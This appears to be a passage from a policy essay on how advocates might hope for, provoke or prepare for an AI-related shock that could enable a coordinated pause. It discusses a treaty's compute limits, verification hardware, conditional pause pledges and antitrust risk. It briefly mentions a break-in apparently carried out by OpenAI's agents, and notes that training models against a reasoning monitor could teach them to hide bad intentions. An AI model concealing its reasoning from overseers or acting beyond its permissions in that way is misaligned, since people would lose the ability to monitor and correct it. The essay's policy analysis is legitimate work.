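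Holly Elmore adds a moral objection in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She says she will never hope for a disaster, because disasters are what she is trying to prevent, and she calls it callous to want one to make campaigning easier. A reader replied that people could instead hope for "windows of opportunity", meaning any moment when policymakers pay unusual attention. That answers her objection if the window opens without a disaster, as with the release of ChatGPT. It doesn't help someone who thinks only deaths will move politicians, and who would even have a reason to leave a dangerous flaw unfixed.

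Expecting a disaster is different from wanting one, however. A city can plan for a flood without hoping for rain.

### Causing alarm

A truthful demonstration can frighten people without hurting anyone. For example, researchers could show officials, under safe conditions, how many more people could make a biological weapon with the help of AI tools. If officials from several countries watched together, each would also know what the others had seen.

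A detailed scenario can also make a danger feel real, but it may not reach many people. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that only the most committed readers will finish *AI 2040*, which has no executive summary because its authors thought the detail was the whole point.

The main danger is exaggeration, which makes rivals and voters discount later warnings. After the July break-in, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research noticed that many people he knew were calling it proof that current alignment methods don't work. He suspected that OpenAI had never applied those methods to some of the models involved, in which case the break-in couldn't show that the methods fail. Alexander pointed out that this was only a guess. But Shlegeris's advice not to claim more than you know holds either way, because people who do will look foolish if the facts turn out differently.

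Even accurate alarms can tire people out if no action follows. They can also divide people. Worry about AI ending humanity has risen among American liberals since 2023 but not among conservatives. A campaign that frightens only one party may raise the national average level of worry while making a treaty harder to ratify, because ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate's votes.

Some people worry that even an accurate warning would no longer mean the same thing to most of the public. Americans in 1957 had three national television networks and one main enemy, so Sputnik meant much the same thing to most of them. Today algorithms show people different news, and people fear different things about AI, such as unemployment, surveillance or extinction.

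Reactions to the July break-in somewhat support this worry. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, shared posts saying that the Chinese open model his company had used had made a "heroic stand". Alexander objected that the model had only analysed the records after OpenAI's agents had achieved their goal, and hadn't identified the culprit. The economist Tyler Cowen found the incident partly reassuring. Alexander compared this to a patient who learns that they have cancer and takes comfort because their first cough was mild.

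But a pause could begin without everyone hearing the same warning. Starting one would take a few dozen executives and officials, who read many of the same reports and did respond to the break-in. Shared public understanding matters more for keeping a law in force after those people leave their jobs.

### How a shock can backfire

Fear of AI can turn into fear of losing the race. In September 2026, two months after the break-in, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An official who thinks this way may respond to a more frightening model by giving it to the armed forces sooner.

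A frightened government could also attack its rival's AI programme. The AI Futures Project describes a "Plan B", in which one leading country takes the danger seriously but doesn't trust the other to stop, so it hacks the rival's data centres, or does something worse, to gain time. Alexander says nobody actively wants this plan. But it becomes more tempting if fear grows while no agreement is available.

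Secrecy is another risk. A government might move the most advanced work into classified laboratories, where outside evaluators can't go and rivals would take longer to notice a broken promise. Developers might also stop looking for problems in their models. Beth Barnes of METR credited OpenAI for testing models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, which shows what the models can do but may embarrass the company. She also praised it for not training models against a detector that reads their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide bad intentions. If politicians punish whichever company reports the most incidents, companies will search less thoroughly for them. A good law would punish a company more for concealing an incident than for having one.

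A response may also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty creates some authoritarian risk, though they think the present course creates more. Intelligence agencies would search for chips, and a council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. A version that officials wrote in a week would probably have fewer safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the French developer Mistral objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has merit, although Mistral has a commercial interest in keeping AI open.

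Finally, a hasty law can block a better one. Suppose Congress responded to the next break-in by copying California's definition of a loss of control, which requires a death or injury, and overriding all state laws on the subject. The new law might not cover the break-in that prompted it. Yet politicians could say they had dealt with the problem, and companies that had paid to comply would resist a second set of rules.

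### What people can prepare

The most complete draft is the treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a new model, measured in basic arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 | Unrestricted |

These limits are strict enough that companies could go on using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, but couldn't train another on that scale. The limits would also be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to find fairly small clusters. A thousand chips that each performed 10^15 useful operations a second would reach the upper limit in about 12 days. The treaty would therefore require chips to be tracked from the factory onwards and restrict research into more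 efficient training.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. They accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet and suggest introducing the treaty in stages.

People who want a plan ready disagree on which one. Under Plan A, countries would keep making AI more capable, but slowly, and use it for safety research. Under what the AI Futures Project calls "Plan S", they would stop making it more capable. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* thinks the best hope is a sudden rise in political will, but that Plan A wouldn't use it well. If that rise came, supporters of the two plans could spend the time arguing. Both plans need a way to catch cheating, so developing one is a sensible place to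 start.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about computing in each other's data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their method would work roughly as follows:

1. While a data centre trains a model, inspected equipment produces short codes from the data and programs in use. The codes don't reveal the data, but they would not match any other data.
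2. The developer later submits the data and programs to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the codes, and test whether the training broke any rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building.

Verification equipment would let each side learn whether its rival had complied without learning the rival's secrets. The risk of exposing secrets was a serious obstacle for the evaluators embedded in AI companies. Some of the equipment might take only months to design and install if it sits in the network rather than on the AI chips, but building new features into the chips would take several years.

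If public alarm makes a pause politically possible for only one year, and verification takes five years to develop, that work has to start four years before the shock. Governments could sign an agreement before they are able to verify it, but the race could easily resume in the meantime.

Agreeing on thresholds before an incident also helps, because no developer knows yet whose model will fail a test first, so each has some reason to accept a fair rule. Once a model has failed, its developer has a reason to argue that the failure doesn't count.

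### What one laboratory can do

Alexander doubts that a laboratory should stop alone. He guesses that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, because its researchers would join competitors and cloud providers would find other customers. Removing it might even speed up AI by concentrating talent in the leading project. The most cautious company would also lose its influence, and others would take its collapse as a warning not to listen to people who worry about AI.

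He gives no calculation for the 10%, and his argument applies to leaving the race more than to slowing down. Anthropic later delayed a training run for six weeks without anything like a collapse. But the argument is a good reason to look for steps that don't require a company to give up its place. Alexander suggests that a laboratory could:

- say plainly that it supports a coordinated slowdown, and would join a voluntary one if all its competitors did;
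- lobby the government and persuade the public;
- have a team work out the details, and then help develop verification technology;
- take seriously any promise to merge with or assist a rival instead of racing it.

Most of these are cheap, so a company could do them for show. Paying engineers to build verification equipment would be more convincing than another statement, and more useful if a shock came.

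### Promises to stop if others stop

In March 2026, the campaign group Stop the AI Race planned rallies outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its one demand was that every chief executive commit publicly to pausing if every other laboratory did the same (SFist, 2026). The writer Robin Sloan, who joined a march, quotes a version of the demand that requires the other laboratories to do so "credibly".

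A reader of *You should come to the AI protest* suggested a form of this promise in which each company agrees to stop once every major company has made the same promise. Suppose the two developers from the first example could sign such a promise and somebody would enforce it. If B signs, A gets 5 by signing and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, the race continues and A gets 2 either way. Signing therefore can't make A worse off, even if A isn't afraid of AI.

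But this is also why a signature is weak evidence that a developer wants to pause. A developer that wants to race can sign safely if it expects another to refuse. Even if both sign, without enforcement A can still get 7 by racing while B pauses. Deterring this requires a penalty of more than 2. The promise must also specify which companies it covers, what work they must stop and for how long, and who checks compliance.

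Researchers could make a similar promise themselves. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes a pledge to leave capabilities work for a set number of months once enough people at every leading laboratory have signed. A website would publish the number of signatures at each company without naming the companies, so researchers could see how many colleagues agreed with them. Signing would carry little risk, but researchers who carried out the pledge could lose their jobs, and those on American work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor.

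When companies promise to pause, the features that make the promise binding also make it legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually rule agreements between competitors to limit output illegal without considering their purpose. A company that pauses on its own faces little legal risk, but commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties are evidence of an agreement. Contracts with a shared auditor, who decides when each company must pause, would be easier to defend but might still be illegal.

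Safety may not be a legal defense, either. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damage it had caused.

Alexander thinks companies should be willing to risk a lawsuit, and that risk would make their promises more believable. A law would work better. If Congress required developers to stop when their models crossed a dangerous threshold, developers that stopped together would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, and the government could penalize any that continued. Felstead sees no sign that such a law is coming. Drafting one now would at least avoid having to write it from scratch during an emergency.

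### Comparing the three with numbers

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a major shock. A good response is worth 100 and a bad one, such as a faster race, is worth −100. Let p be the chance that the response is good if nobody prepares. Then

value of waiting = 0.5 × (100p − 100(1 − p)) = 50(2p − 1)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shock has a 50% chance of happening and the odds of a good response to it are even. A campaign to cause alarm takes 5 units of resources and raises the chance of a shock to 60%, but doesn't improve the response. Preparing takes the same resources and leaves the chance of a shock at 50%, but raises the odds of a good response to three to one.

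| Chance of a good response without preparation | Waiting | Causing alarm | Preparing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −48 | −63 | −49 |
| 20% | −30 | −41 | −12 |
| 50% | 0 | −5 | 20 |
| 80% | 30 | 31 | 37 |
| 95% | 45 | 49 | 43 |

Preparing for a shock is most useful when the response to it could be good or bad. Someone who is sure that governments will either fail or succeed has little reason to prepare. Causing alarm is the best choice only for someone who is very confident that people will respond well.

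Two of the eight historical shocks led to lasting joint restraint. If we take p to be about 25% on that basis, preparing beats waiting by 20. The true p could be much lower or higher, but preparing is better for any value from about 3% to 92%.

Preparation can be worthwhile even if a shock is unlikely. With p at 50%, it is worthwhile if the chance of a shock is above 10%. Whether preparation improves the response matters more. If it raised the odds by only a tenth, it would never be worthwhile in this example, so a draft treaty that no government would sign is worth very little.

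Preparation also strengthens the case for causing alarm. At a p of 50%, an alarm campaign loses 5 on its own but breaks even once preparation has raised the chance of a good response to 75%. At a p of 80%, adding the campaign to preparation gains about 3. Campaigners who want to frighten people therefore have good reason to help with preparation first.
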